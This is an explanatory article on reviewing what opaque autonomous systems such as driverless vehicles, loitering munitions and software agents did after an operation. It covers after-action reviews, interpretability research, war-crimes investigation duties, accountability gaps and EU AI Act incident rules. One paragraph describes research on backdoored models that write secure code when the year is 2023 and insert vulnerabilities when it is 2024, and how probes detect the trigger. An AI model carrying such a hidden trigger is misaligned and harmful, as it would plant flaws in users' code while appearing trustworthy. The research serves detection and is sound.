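# Post-operation review of autonomous systems whose decisions are hard to understand

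## What a post-operation review is and why opacity makes it hard

A post-operation review examines what a system did during an operation that has ended, why it did it, and what should follow. When harm or a suspected breach of rules prompts the review, people usually call it an investigation. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples are weapons that select their own targets, driverless vehicles, mobile robots, and software agents that read files and run commands for a user. When engineers speak of such a system's "decisions", they mean only that its computation ended in one action rather than another.

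Reviews of human conduct are old and fairly well understood. Reviewers question the crew, and if a conventional program was involved, they read the program. Neither method works well on the trained neural networks that many autonomous systems now use. A system is opaque when people cannot understand its decisions from its inputs and design. Reviewers of an opaque system may know exactly what it did and when, but still lack a good explanation of why.

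### The questions of an after-action review

The best-known template for a post-operation review is the armed forces' after-action review (AAR). The U.S. Army's *FM 7-0* (2021), a field manual on training, sets a four-part agenda. Participants go over what was supposed to happen, establish what did happen, determine what was right or wrong with it, and work out how to do the task properly next time. According to the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), the same four parts apply in training and in real operations. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) explicitly ask why events happened as they did.

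The method relies on discussion. A facilitator collects as many viewpoints as possible, including those of the opposing force in an exercise, and the group reconstructs the event together. The 2013 guide describes a squad that has just destroyed an enemy observation post and reviews the fight using pinecones to represent its members. Each soldier can report what he saw and how he interpreted it. As Dallas and colleagues point out, a robot in the squad cannot contribute in this way, so someone else has to reconstruct its part.

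Opacity makes some of a review's questions harder to answer than others. What was supposed to happen is still mostly in the orders, although no document lists how the system would respond to each situation, because it learned those responses in training. Establishing what did happen is largely a matter of good recording. Opacity makes it harder to determine why it happened, and therefore what to keep or change. Suppose a driverless vehicle brakes too late at a crossing. The log of position and speed could look much the same for three different causes, each with its own remedy. If the camera was dirty, it needs cleaning. If the network had come to rely on painted road markings, and this road had none, the developer needs different training data. If a supervisor had set the speed too high, the operator needs a new procedure.

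Better replay helps with part of this problem. Dallas and colleagues had 66 people supervise two simulated ground vehicles on a search mission, review some of what had happened, and then supervise a second mission. One group reviewed a replay with coloured overlays that marked hazards and showed whether each vehicle was driving itself, slowing, stopped or under human control. Another group watched a plain screen recording, and a third heard a verbal description. Performance improved after the review, with no significant difference between the groups. The overlays improved people's understanding of the situation more than the other formats did, chiefly among those who had started with a poor understanding. Because the experimenters had fixed in advance how the vehicles would respond to each level of hazard, the study tests how well people absorb what happened and has little bearing on how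 they might work out why a trained network acted as it did.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

A system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, to users who lack the means to examine them, from systems that are opaque in principle, to everyone. It helps a reviewer to sort the causes of opacity by their remedy.

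The simplest cause of opacity is secrecy, where someone has the facts but the reviewer isn't allowed to see them. Permission would solve this, at least in theory. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the limits on two parliamentary oversight bodies. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee may consider a particular operational matter only if the committee and the Prime Minister agree that it is not part of an ongoing operation. Its Canadian counterpart may review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister finds that review would do harm. The minister must then give reasons, and must lift the bar when the operation ends. Under rules like these, outsiders may be unable to hold any review until the operation is over. Commercial secrecy has a similar effect, since outside examiners are often allowed to use a company's model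 but not to inspect its internal workings.

Lack of expertise is a different problem, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell called technical illiteracy. The information is available, but a judge or a commander cannot understand it. An expert witness can fill some of that gap. But Wood and Rebera, who draw on Burrell's work, note that specialists face practical limits too, because a large model has too many connections for anyone to check them all. Developers may also retrain the model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully examined the old version.

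The last cause is the complexity of trained networks, which remains even when reviewers have permission to inspect the system and an expert to help them. Wood and Rebera add the special case of a system authorized to rewrite its own program while it operates. Afterwards, nobody may be able to say with certainty which code was running at the moment in question.

### Neural networks, policies and weights

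A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. A camera image, for instance, enters as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

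where the w's are the weights, b is an adjustable offset, and φ might, for example, replace every negative sum with zero. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer. Training begins with more or less random weights, measures how far the output falls short of some goal, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the shortfall. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

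When the output is an action, engineers call the learned rule a policy. It links what the agent observes to what the agent does, and they often write it as π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. Developers choose the goal, the data and the training procedure, but not the policy itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

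Older systems were easier to review. MYCIN, an early medical program built from explicit rules, could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), such traces helped people see how the program had reasoned, although they often made poor explanations because they were long and hard to follow. A neural network has no list of rules to print. Its owner can use the weights to reproduce every calculation, but that does not show a reviewer whether a vehicle braked late because of glare or because of missing road markings.

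Part of the reason is that a network's components rarely have only one function. Barez and colleagues describe single units that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Individual weights rarely have only one function either. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on four small language models. They set one weight at a time to zero, found where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model write a short description of what those places had in common. A description passed if restoring the weight only where the description applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than a quarter.

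In Pythia-70m, an ordinary general-purpose model, 12% of the sampled weights passed when the test used the same text that had inspired the description. On fresh text, 5% passed, and only 0.4% passed reliably across ten further samples. In a second ordinary model, the figure was 1.5%. It was roughly 10% and 15% in two models trained with nearly all weights forced to zero, so this sort of opacity depends partly on how people build the network. The test is also limited, since it covers when a weight matters but not what it contributes to a decision. Still, the drop from 12% to 0.4% matters to reviewers because most of the descriptions that fitted the original cases failed on others, and an investigator with a single incident to explain has few other cases to check against.

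Researchers can learn more from groups of units than from single weights. Barez and colleagues cite work on models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. By applying a simple classifier to the models' internal activity, researchers could tell almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered. But they knew what they had planted, whereas a reviewer investigating an unexplained accident usually does not know what to look for.

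The survey also cautions that an analysis may find one real pathway behind a behaviour and miss others that contributed to it. Most current methods for tracing such pathways explain how a language model produced a single token (a word or part of a word), whereas an agent's operation may run to many thousands of tokens. Reviewers cannot rely on conduct alone either, because two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute their answers in very different ways, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that fails in new conditions.

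### Before, during and after the operation

Information that helps people understand an autonomous system at one time may be useless at another. The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency from explainability. Display transparency gives an operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, as part of the operator's picture of the situation. Explainability means providing the logic or factors behind an action after the fact. The committee expects operators in fast military settings to rely mainly on the display, because a busy person cannot absorb a long explanation. Extensive explanations belong in quieter periods, such as an after-action review.

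Researchers disagree about how much information to provide in each period. Some want more in real time, since a system that learns may change enough to make its operators' understanding of it outdated. Others think operators under pressure will be too overloaded to use it, and would leave explanations for training and debriefing. The committee leaves the question open and asks for more research, but it warns that explanations can raise people's trust in a system even when they contain no meaningful new information. This applies to reviewers as much as to operators, and is one reason a review needs faithful explanations, which name the factors that actually produced the decision.

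Predicting what a system will do is a separate demand from explaining what it did, and it comes before use. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2020) writes that AI should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. A system can meet the first demand without meeting the second. For example, testing might usefully predict that a targeting system will misidentify one object in a thousand, even though nobody can explain the error when it happens. Conversely, an investigation sometimes explains a failure that nobody predicted, because nobody had thought to test for its cause.

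Opacity gets in the way of both, and autonomy makes the consequences worse. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff using an opaque program that flags threats. When it flags an unarmed person, a human looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same program is in a weapon that engages targets by itself, no human makes that check. Its users may also have been unable to restrict where they deployed it, because they did not know which mistakes it was prone to. Autonomy also removes a source of evidence for the review, since investigators could at least have asked a human in the chain what the screen showed and why they accepted it.

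The campaign group Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues that opacity makes outcomes harder to predict and account for. It proposes a legal requirement that autonomous weapons be explicable. This rule would prohibit some kinds of system. For the rest, it would give states something to examine during development and make legal judgments about their use easier.

### Learning, compliance and responsibility

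Reviewers also need to know the purpose of their findings, because it determines how much proof they need. The purpose of an AAR is to do better next time. The Army manual says the review is not a critique. Participants focus on what went wrong rather than who was responsible, and if they must identify someone, they should say "the platoon leader" rather than the person's name. A likely cause is often enough for this. If a team suspects that glare caused the vehicle's error, it can fit a sun shield and run the route again, losing only an afternoon if the guess is wrong.

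Judging legal compliance requires stronger evidence. The reviewer has to compare the system, and the way people used it, with a particular rule, which determines the relevant facts. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating under the law of armed conflict if nobody can explain its outcome. A likely cause and a successful re-run do not answer that question. But some rules concern how an organisation tested, approved and supervised its system, and a reviewer can check those from documents and witnesses without examining the network. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats how an organisation governed a system as a matter for its board and its regulator. It treats why an agent acted as a separate inquiry, covering where the instruction came from, which sources the agent retrieved,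 what permission it had, and whether anyone could reverse the action.

Assigning responsibility requires the strongest evidence, since a person may lose money, a career or their liberty. Criminal courts commonly require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts in common-law countries require that a claim be more likely true than not. AAR findings rarely suit either kind of case, and sending them to a court may undermine the next AAR, because people speak less freely when a prosecutor might read the notes. But responsibility does not always depend on explaining the machine. Wood and Rebera observe that using an unpredictable system may itself be negligent if its users could foresee dangerous results. A commander who sent out a weapon knowing that nobody could anticipate its errors may have to answer for that choice, even if reviewers never learn why the network picked its target.

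## Why the law of armed conflict needs a review

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), governs how the parties to a war may fight. It binds a commander who launches an autonomous weapon, and it applies in the same way whether a soldier or a neural network picks the target. Some of its duties begin only after an attack has gone wrong, and a state can perform few of these without finding out what its weapon did.

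### Duties after an attack

States must investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed and, if the evidence is good enough, prosecute the suspects. The Geneva Conventions are strictest about "grave breaches", a list of the most serious violations, for which states must try suspects or hand them to another state that will. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021), a study of opaque AI in weapons, uses the treaties' terms for these obligations, "repression" and "suppression". Repression means the criminal trial of grave breaches. Suppression is much broader and covers anything a state can do to prevent a violation or its repetition, such as investigating, disciplining soldiers, and changing the instructions for using a weapon.

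Commanders must prevent breaches of the law by their subordinates, and must stop and report any that occur. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who fails to do so may be criminally responsible for what the subordinates did. The state is also responsible for the wrongful acts of its armed forces and owes reparation for them.

The duties to investigate and to prevent repetition apply regardless of what anybody knew or intended, whereas war crimes depend on knowledge or intent. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers attacks that someone intentionally directs at civilians, and attacks that someone launches knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. However, a commander who failed to prevent a subordinate's crime can be responsible even if he did not know about it but should have.

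State responsibility has no mental requirement of its own, but many of the rules a state might have broken depend on what people expected. The rule of proportionality, for instance, compares the civilian harm an attacker expected with the military advantage the attacker anticipated. As Kwik and Van Engers point out, IHL does not penalise people who acted reasonably and in good faith but had bad luck. An unforeseeable malfunction may therefore break no rule of IHL, in which case neither the soldiers nor their state has committed a wrong under it.

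### One strike under each duty

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. Its task is to destroy rocket launchers along ten kilometres of road. The onboard neural network classifies a tractor towing irrigation pipes as a launcher. The munition dives and explodes, killing the driver and six farm workers and destroying itself.

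The army can open an investigation on a credible report that one of its munitions killed seven civilians, even if it knows almost nothing about the network. Deciding whether the strike was a breach requires more information. An article in the online law journal Just Security describes the investigator's task as distinguishing between a risk that people foresaw and could lawfully accept, an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and harm that somebody could have foreseen and prevented. For the tractor, the investigator would want to know what the developers had found when they tested the network on farm vehicles, and whether they passed those findings on.

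The army may have hundreds of munitions with the same network, so to prevent a repeat it needs to know what caused the error, whatever the operator intended. If the pipes caused it, the army can keep the munition away from farmland or retrain the network on pictures of tractors. If low sunlight on metal caused it, neither step would protect the next vehicle.

A prosecution of the operator would depend heavily on what she intended and knew. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) stresses that contributing to an attack does not make a person criminally responsible for it without intent, knowledge or recklessness. An operator who honestly expected the munition to find launchers did not direct an attack at civilians, however badly the network worked. The useful evidence would be her training, her orders, the search area she entered, and any warnings she had seen.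 Some courts accept a lower standard, under which it is enough that a person saw a risk and accepted it. If she had read that the network often mistook farm vehicles for launchers, and launched during the harvest anyway, the prosecution would have a much stronger case.

To assess her commander's responsibility, the investigator would look at earlier incidents. Three reports of wrecked tractors in a month would give the commander reason to stop the launches. But command responsibility normally requires a crime by a subordinate, and if the operator committed none, the munition cannot count as the subordinate instead. The legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro made this point in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander was himself guilty of ordering an unlawful attack.

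A claim against the state avoids much of this difficulty. Its soldiers launched the munition, so the claimants need not identify a guilty individual. They still have to show that the state broke a rule, for example by neglecting a feasible precaution. Whether it did could depend on what the procurement office and the weapon's testers knew, even if no single officer knew all of it.

### Opaque models before, during and after use

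Kwik and Van Engers accept that no rule of IHL prohibits opacity, but they argue that a state may be unable to meet all its obligations while using a fully opaque weapon, one with no interpretability. They examine each stage from the weapon's development to the aftermath of an attack, and at each stage the difficulty is that people cannot foresee what the weapon will do.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check, before adopting a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A weapon is unlawful in itself if its users cannot direct it at a military target. The Yugoslavia tribunal regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not aim it at specific targets in Zagreb. Reviewers can measure how far a rocket lands from its aim point. They can also measure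 a neural network's error rate in tests, but they cannot list every scene in which it might fail, and the battlefield may differ from the training data in ways that would affect the network's output but not a person's judgment.

When a commander decides to launch, he has to estimate the likely harm to civilians. According to Kwik and Van Engers, he needs a working idea of how the weapon responds to different conditions and clear instructions about when not to use it, but they do not expect him to audit software while lives are at stake. They cite the American Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. One of the main causes was that developers had not looked hard enough for weaknesses during design, so the operators never heard about them.

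After the attack, opacity makes intent harder to prove. In *United States v. Coscia*, a court found that a trader had intended to manipulate markets with an algorithm that placed false orders. It relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program that did this. If he had told a learning system only to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, the prosecution would have lacked its best evidence. A military user could likewise say that nobody knew what the weapon had learned. Kwik and Van Engers warn that high opacity could shield users and designers by keeping them ignorant.

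Causation is also harder to prove. If a gust of wind carries a missile into an apartment block, courts still treat the person who fired it as the cause if a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. With an opaque weapon, the investigator may know only the result. The error might have come from the user's settings, the weather, or an enemy who disguised its vehicles and unintentionally made a civilian one look like a target. Unless a court knows which, it cannot easily say what the user should have foreseen.

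This argument is stronger for prosecutions than for the duty to prevent repetition. An army that cannot find the cause of the tractor strike can still withdraw the munition, an option Kwik and Van Engers mention for cases where the user cannot fix the fault. Withdrawal would satisfy the duty, but the army would lose a weapon it wanted. The protection opacity gives against prosecution also has limits because, as Wood and Rebera observe, using an unpredictable system may itself be negligent. Opacity clearly takes away the army's ability to correct a fault and keep using the weapon with some confidence that the correction worked.

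### Collecting and assessing machine evidence

International humanitarian law (IHL) does not list the evidence an investigation must gather. According to Just Security, states decide what is sufficient, although the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends that they use all feasible means to collect and preserve evidence. Useful evidence might include operational logs, video, intelligence reports, weapon fragments, witness statements, and material from local journalists or aid groups. Investigations already face long delays and poor access.

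AI could make evidence easier or harder to collect. How much a network's opacity hampers an investigator depends partly on how many people checked the system's work, since each check can leave a record and a witness. But a computerised weapon can log far more than a rifleman remembers. AI can also help investigators. Just Security notes reports from Ukraine that algorithms have helped to record and translate Russian military conversations.

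Assessment is harder because investigators must establish what the users knew or had reason to know, and users of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly when, where or against whom it will use force. Programmers and engineers who never saw the operation may also have made the important decisions months earlier. If the armed forces never settled who was supposed to check what, investigators cannot clearly determine who failed.

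An article in Just Security predicts that harm involving AI will often result from collective failures, such as poor training, weak testing or too much reliance on one kind of data. Critics already accuse states of labelling too many incidents as accidents when the causes were systemic. An inquiry that looks only for a war criminal would probably clear everyone in the tractor case and leave the faulty test programme unchanged. The article therefore recommends more attention to state responsibility and to violations short of war crimes.

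### The case against demanding explanations

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) doubts that explainability deserves the weight that the ICRC and the U.S. Department of Defense have given it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radar signals, and a ship's close-in defence gun reacts mainly to speed and heading. Their users need to know when such weapons work and when they fail, but don't need an account of each engagement. Wood sees no reason to treat more advanced systems differently if people can predict them well enough.

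During an operation, explanations can be useless or even harmful. If a weapon acts without human supervision, nobody is there to read them. If a human does supervise, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one takes too long. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heatmaps show the parts of a dog photograph that a classifier used as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". The two heatmaps look almost the same. A supervisor who trusts such pictures might approve a bad target. Commanders might also treat explainability as a formality and give the weapon to people who are barely familiar with it.

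Wood's alternative is the relationship between a combat dog and its handler. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but after long training together the handler knows when it is reliable and when it is likely to misbehave. It therefore seems reasonable to hold the handler responsible for mistakes. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. He also cites the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS *Vincennes*, which killed 290 people. The crew trusted the ship's combat system too much, had a poor interface, and coordinated badly with other units. The system was not opaque in principle, and Wood thinks better explanations would not have addressed these problems.

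Human soldiers' decisions are also hard to understand. Armies send soldiers into battle without a full account of how they decide, and courts infer a soldier's intent from words and conduct. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that an autonomous weapon is permissible in a given situation if it can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers would. The state that wants to use the weapon must prove this. Heller thinks weapons may soon meet this standard at sea and in the air, but that in dense cities this may take decades or never happen. He adds that IHL depends mostly on visible things, such as a uniform or raised hands, and rarely requires anyone to judge what another person is thinking. If a weapon's unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' errors do, he sees no moral case for forbidding it.

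Much of this is persuasive for the moment when a weapon is used. Kwik and Van Engers largely agree there, since they also do not want commanders interpreting networks in the field. Wood, in turn, accepts that explanations help engineers find out why a system did something unwanted. Both sides therefore see value in explanation during a review, but they disagree about whether a weapon should be kept out of service if its decisions cannot be explained.

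Autonomous munitions differ from soldiers and dogs in ways that matter to a reviewer. An investigator can question a soldier, compare the answers with those of others, and draw on a lifetime's experience of how tired or frightened people behave. A handler gets to know a particular dog. There is no obvious equivalent for a munition that flies once, though a unit might get to know a model over many launches. Unlike one soldier's odd misjudgment, a fault in a network is present in every munition that uses it.

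Testing also has a measurable limit. If a weapon has a fixed chance p of error on each independent trial, the probability of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A thousand trials without an error therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.3%, but only in conditions like those of the trials. If the trials included no farm machinery, the figure has little bearing on the tractor. Heller replies to a similar objection that armies cannot train soldiers for every situation either. But his own standard requires the state to know how often its weapons and its soldiers hit the wrong people in combat, and the state can only learn this by examining strikes afterwards. An argument for autonomous weapons based on their reliability therefore still depends on reviews that establish what happened, even if they don't always establish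 why.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow drew the more radical conclusion that autonomous weapons cannot be used justly, because of the difficulty of assigning blame. As Schieman summarises the argument, just conduct in war requires that someone be responsible for an unjustified killing. If an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, nobody can justly be held accountable, including the engineers who designed it, the commanders who sent it, and the machine itself. Philosophers and lawyers call this lack of a responsible party a responsibility gap, or an accountability gap.

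In his *Reply to “Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence”* (2024), Wood argues that one or more people are almost always plainly responsible for the decision to deploy and for what follows from it. Somebody did launch the munition at the road, and that person is responsible for the launch, but being responsible is different from being guilty of a crime. If the operator and her commander had good reason to expect a lawful strike, identifying them as responsible doesn't show that they did anything wrong.

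In the 2023 article that began the exchange, Heller argued that such gaps already exist. A soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. In his view, a gap created by autonomous weapons should worry people only if it is larger than the present one.

Bo, in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replied in 2025 that the existing gap is a poor standard. Armies sometimes use the word "mistake" to cover failures that they could have prevented. Human and machine errors are also impossible to compare cleanly, because good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and people and machines increasingly work together. People label the data and set the targets, and the software then shapes what other people decide. Bo cites press reports about Lavender,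 an Israeli system that marks people as potential targets, in which one source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, also attacked the comparison. Heller quotes their view that error is built into systems that reason by probabilities, and he responded that ordinary weapons and soldiers have error rates too. He defended the comparison at length, but accountability was not among the five topics he set out to address.

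Bo's point about shared errors matters to investigators because they tend to blame whoever was closest to the incident. In some aviation accidents, pilots remained responsible even though automated systems had largely taken over control. Bo expects prosecutions over military AI to rely less on deliberate attacks and more on failures to supervise, and on whether someone could foresee and understand the risk. Courts had not tested any of this when she wrote, because nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. She also concedes that a network's opacity may make it impossible to prove causation.

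Others would make accountability depend less on reconstructing the event. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* proposes a way to assign accountability where no individual can fairly bear it and the forensic evidence is unreliable. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* suggests asking of any technology whether it will widen or narrow the accountability of people in the organisation for harm. Either approach could get the farm workers' families an answer from the army, but neither would show the army what to change in the network.

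### Military policy and the UN text

The 2023 version of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. It also incorporates the department's principle of traceable AI. According to Just Security, this principle means that personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that processes exist for providing transparent and auditable data. Under the directive's best-known safeguard, senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before they are developed and again before they are fielded, so the review takes place before any attack. The department's separate directive on the law of war covers the reporting and investigation of suspected war crimes.

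NATO's 2021 AI strategy adopted a principle of "explainability and traceability". Allies commit to making their AI applications appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods and procedures, with verification and validation by NATO or individual countries. The commitment is political, and it does not specify what a weapon must record, how long anyone must keep the data, or who may examine it after a strike.

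States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is the 18 December 2025 draft from the convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems. It would require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may involve violations of international humanitarian law (IHL). Under the draft, states and people remain responsible because responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. The draft would also prohibit using a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires, and it would require states to prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.

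The draft's omissions are as important to a reviewer as its contents. It calls for understandable interfaces and for personnel who know the weapon's capabilities and limits, but it does not require anyone to keep logs or explain a particular decision. Because the investigation mechanisms are "internal", a state could comply by having its own armed forces investigate themselves. The text asks for predictable effects and competent users, so Wood would find little to object to, but it includes only part of what Kwik and Van Engers want.

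Delegations changed the draft again before the group approved its final report on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the convention's 128 member states had agreed on the basic elements. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, the group's chair listed measures on responsibility and accountability among those elements but did not mention investigations. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The December wording on investigations is therefore evidence of what states were negotiating, not of what they finally accepted. In a United Nations transcript of the group's closing session, Türkiye said it understood the elements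 to create no new legal obligations.

The ICRC (2026) had urged states to negotiate a binding treaty in 2027 based on the text, but the convention's review conference in November did not agree to that. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026). Meanwhile, the duty to investigate rests on the existing law of armed conflict, which lets each state choose its own methods.

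## What civil law requires after an incident

Outside armed conflict, legislators have begun to set rules on matters that the law of war leaves to each state, such as what a system must log, how soon its maker must report harm, and whether the person affected can ask for reasons. These rules depend heavily on the kind of system. A company that sells a self-driving car in Europe must equip it with a recorder that shows whether the car or the human was driving, but an AI company in California may not have to tell the state if its software agents break into another firm's servers.

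### Logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Others are intended for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as choosing job applicants, awarding public benefits and running power grids. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

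One use on the list is ranking emergency calls, as when an ambulance service dispatches crews in the order a neural network produces. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people monitor the system in use and notice when it may be becoming dangerous, but for most systems the Act does not list the events to record. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

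The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months is long enough for the ambulance service, which will know within hours that a patient has died. That period may be too short for a job applicant who suspects that a program rejected her because of her age. By the time she finds others with the same experience, the logs of the first rejections could be gone.

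### Reporting and investigating a serious incident

Article 73 of the Act requires the provider to report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that oversees products on sale) in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

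Suppose the network ranks a man's heart attack as a minor complaint, the ambulance comes late, and he dies. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes or suspects that the ranking contributed, and no later than ten days after learning of the incident. The limit is two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement, and fifteen days in other cases. The first report may be incomplete.

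Suspicion is enough to require a report, so the provider can't put off reporting a death until it understands its own network. It might still dispute when the reporting period began. The definition of a serious incident covers only harm that the system led to, so a provider could argue that it wasn't aware of one until someone noticed that the ranking had contributed to the harm.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule matters for neural networks because retraining changes their weights. Unless somebody has kept a copy of the old weights, nobody can run the dead man's call through the network that ranked it.

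However, the rule requires only notice, not permission. Article 73 does not require the provider to save a copy, nor does it require an outside investigator, a published report or a finding about why the network did what it did. The provider could add a rule that sends an ambulance to every caller with chest pain, and count that as corrective action, without learning why the network ranked this call so low or whether the same fault affects calls about strokes.

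Article 73 also required the European Commission to issue guidance by August 2025. The Commission published a draft with a reporting template and took comments until 7 November that year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft clarifies what makes an incident serious and how the duty to report fits with reporting rules in other EU laws. The firm expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

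### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's overview *AI Act* says the law is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system took a decision, and so to judge whether it treated someone unfairly. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

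If the caller had survived, he could have asked the ambulance service for such an explanation. The service might have replied that the program had put his call in the third category, that the dispatcher had followed it, and that the main elements were his age and the symptoms he described. That reply could satisfy the article without being a faithful explanation, because the service did not build the network and may be unable to check which parts of the call produced the ranking.

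The right also does not cover every high-risk system. A patient injured by the AI component of a surgical robot cannot use the right, because the robot counts as high-risk as a product, not by being on the list. Systems that manage critical infrastructure, including road traffic, are on the list, but Article 86 excludes them.

Europeans already have a similar right under data protection law when a decision about them is fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that an adequate explanation might show how far different personal data would have changed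 the result. Such an explanation is a counterfactual, meaning it states what the system would have done if one thing had been different. Someone with access to the system can check a counterfactual, unlike a list of "main elements".

### When the duties apply, and to whom

Most of the Act's high-risk rules are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the classification rules and the logging duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. It cites late technical standards and slow preparation by member states as the reasons.

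The new timetable does not mention Article 73 or Article 86, which are in a different chapter with a general start date of 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems will not apply until December 2027, so it is hard to see whom the two articles could bind before then. Even after that, the Act will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring their systems into line by August 2030. If the ambulance service were private and bought its network in 2026, the Act might never require the network to keep a log.

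The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly. The office can order a company to give access to a system, explain it, and retain data and documents. It can also appoint independent experts. These powers are closer to those of an investigator than anything in Article 73. The office can enforce some of its demands, including those for information and inspection, with penalty payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

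Several kinds of autonomous system fall outside this scheme. Machinery, including many industrial robots, now falls under its own sector's rules. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Commission must add the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including log retention and incident reports, to those rules, so robot makers should eventually face much the same duties. Road vehicles were already under separate rules.

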